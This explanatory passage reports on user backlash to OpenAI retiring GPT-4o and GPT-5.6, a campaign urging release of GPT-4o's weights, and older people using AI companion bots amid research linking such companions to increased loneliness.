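OpenAI's announcement that it would retire GPT-4o caused more anger, TechRadar reported. Some users tried to build their own versions of the model, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI went ahead with the retirement but kept GPT-4o available to software developers, as it confirmed in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

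Eight months later, the campaign to save GPT-4o was still going, according to the Chinese report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026). In October, one supporter proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run it. He did not ask for the training data or methods, comparing his request to keeping a dish without demanding the recipe. He pointed out that OpenAI considered the model too old to keep offering but too valuable to give away. OpenAI could reply that it could no longer correct or withdraw the model once the weights were public. The version for developers is also due to shut down, on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

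Users mourned GPT-5.6 as well as GPT-4o. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that when OpenAI set a retirement date for the model in November 2026, fans called the change "painful" and said its replacement was worse. This suggests that warmth was only part of the problem, and that people also dislike losing a tool they have learned to rely on.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o partly fits Altman's account of iterative deployment. After people objected, the company restored the model and added controls over tone. But bringing the model back only delayed its removal by about six months, and OpenAI alone decided when to remove it.

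### Older people and AI companions

In October 2025, Nieva and Shrivastava reported on older people who talk to AI bots to relieve loneliness, in nursing homes and in their own homes. One user described a modest benefit, saying the calls were "not about anything that's really important, but it gives me something to do".

The second International AI Safety Report, published in early 2026 by more than 100 experts, was less encouraging. According to The Rundown, it cited studies linking AI companions to increased loneliness and reduced social interaction. The link may exist partly because lonely people have more reason to seek out a companion. It may also have little relevance to a nursing home resident with few visitors, who has little social contact to lose and might otherwise spend the afternoon alone. The greater risk may be that relatives and staff visit less because they know the bot will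 call, and interviews with the people who take the calls might not reveal that.
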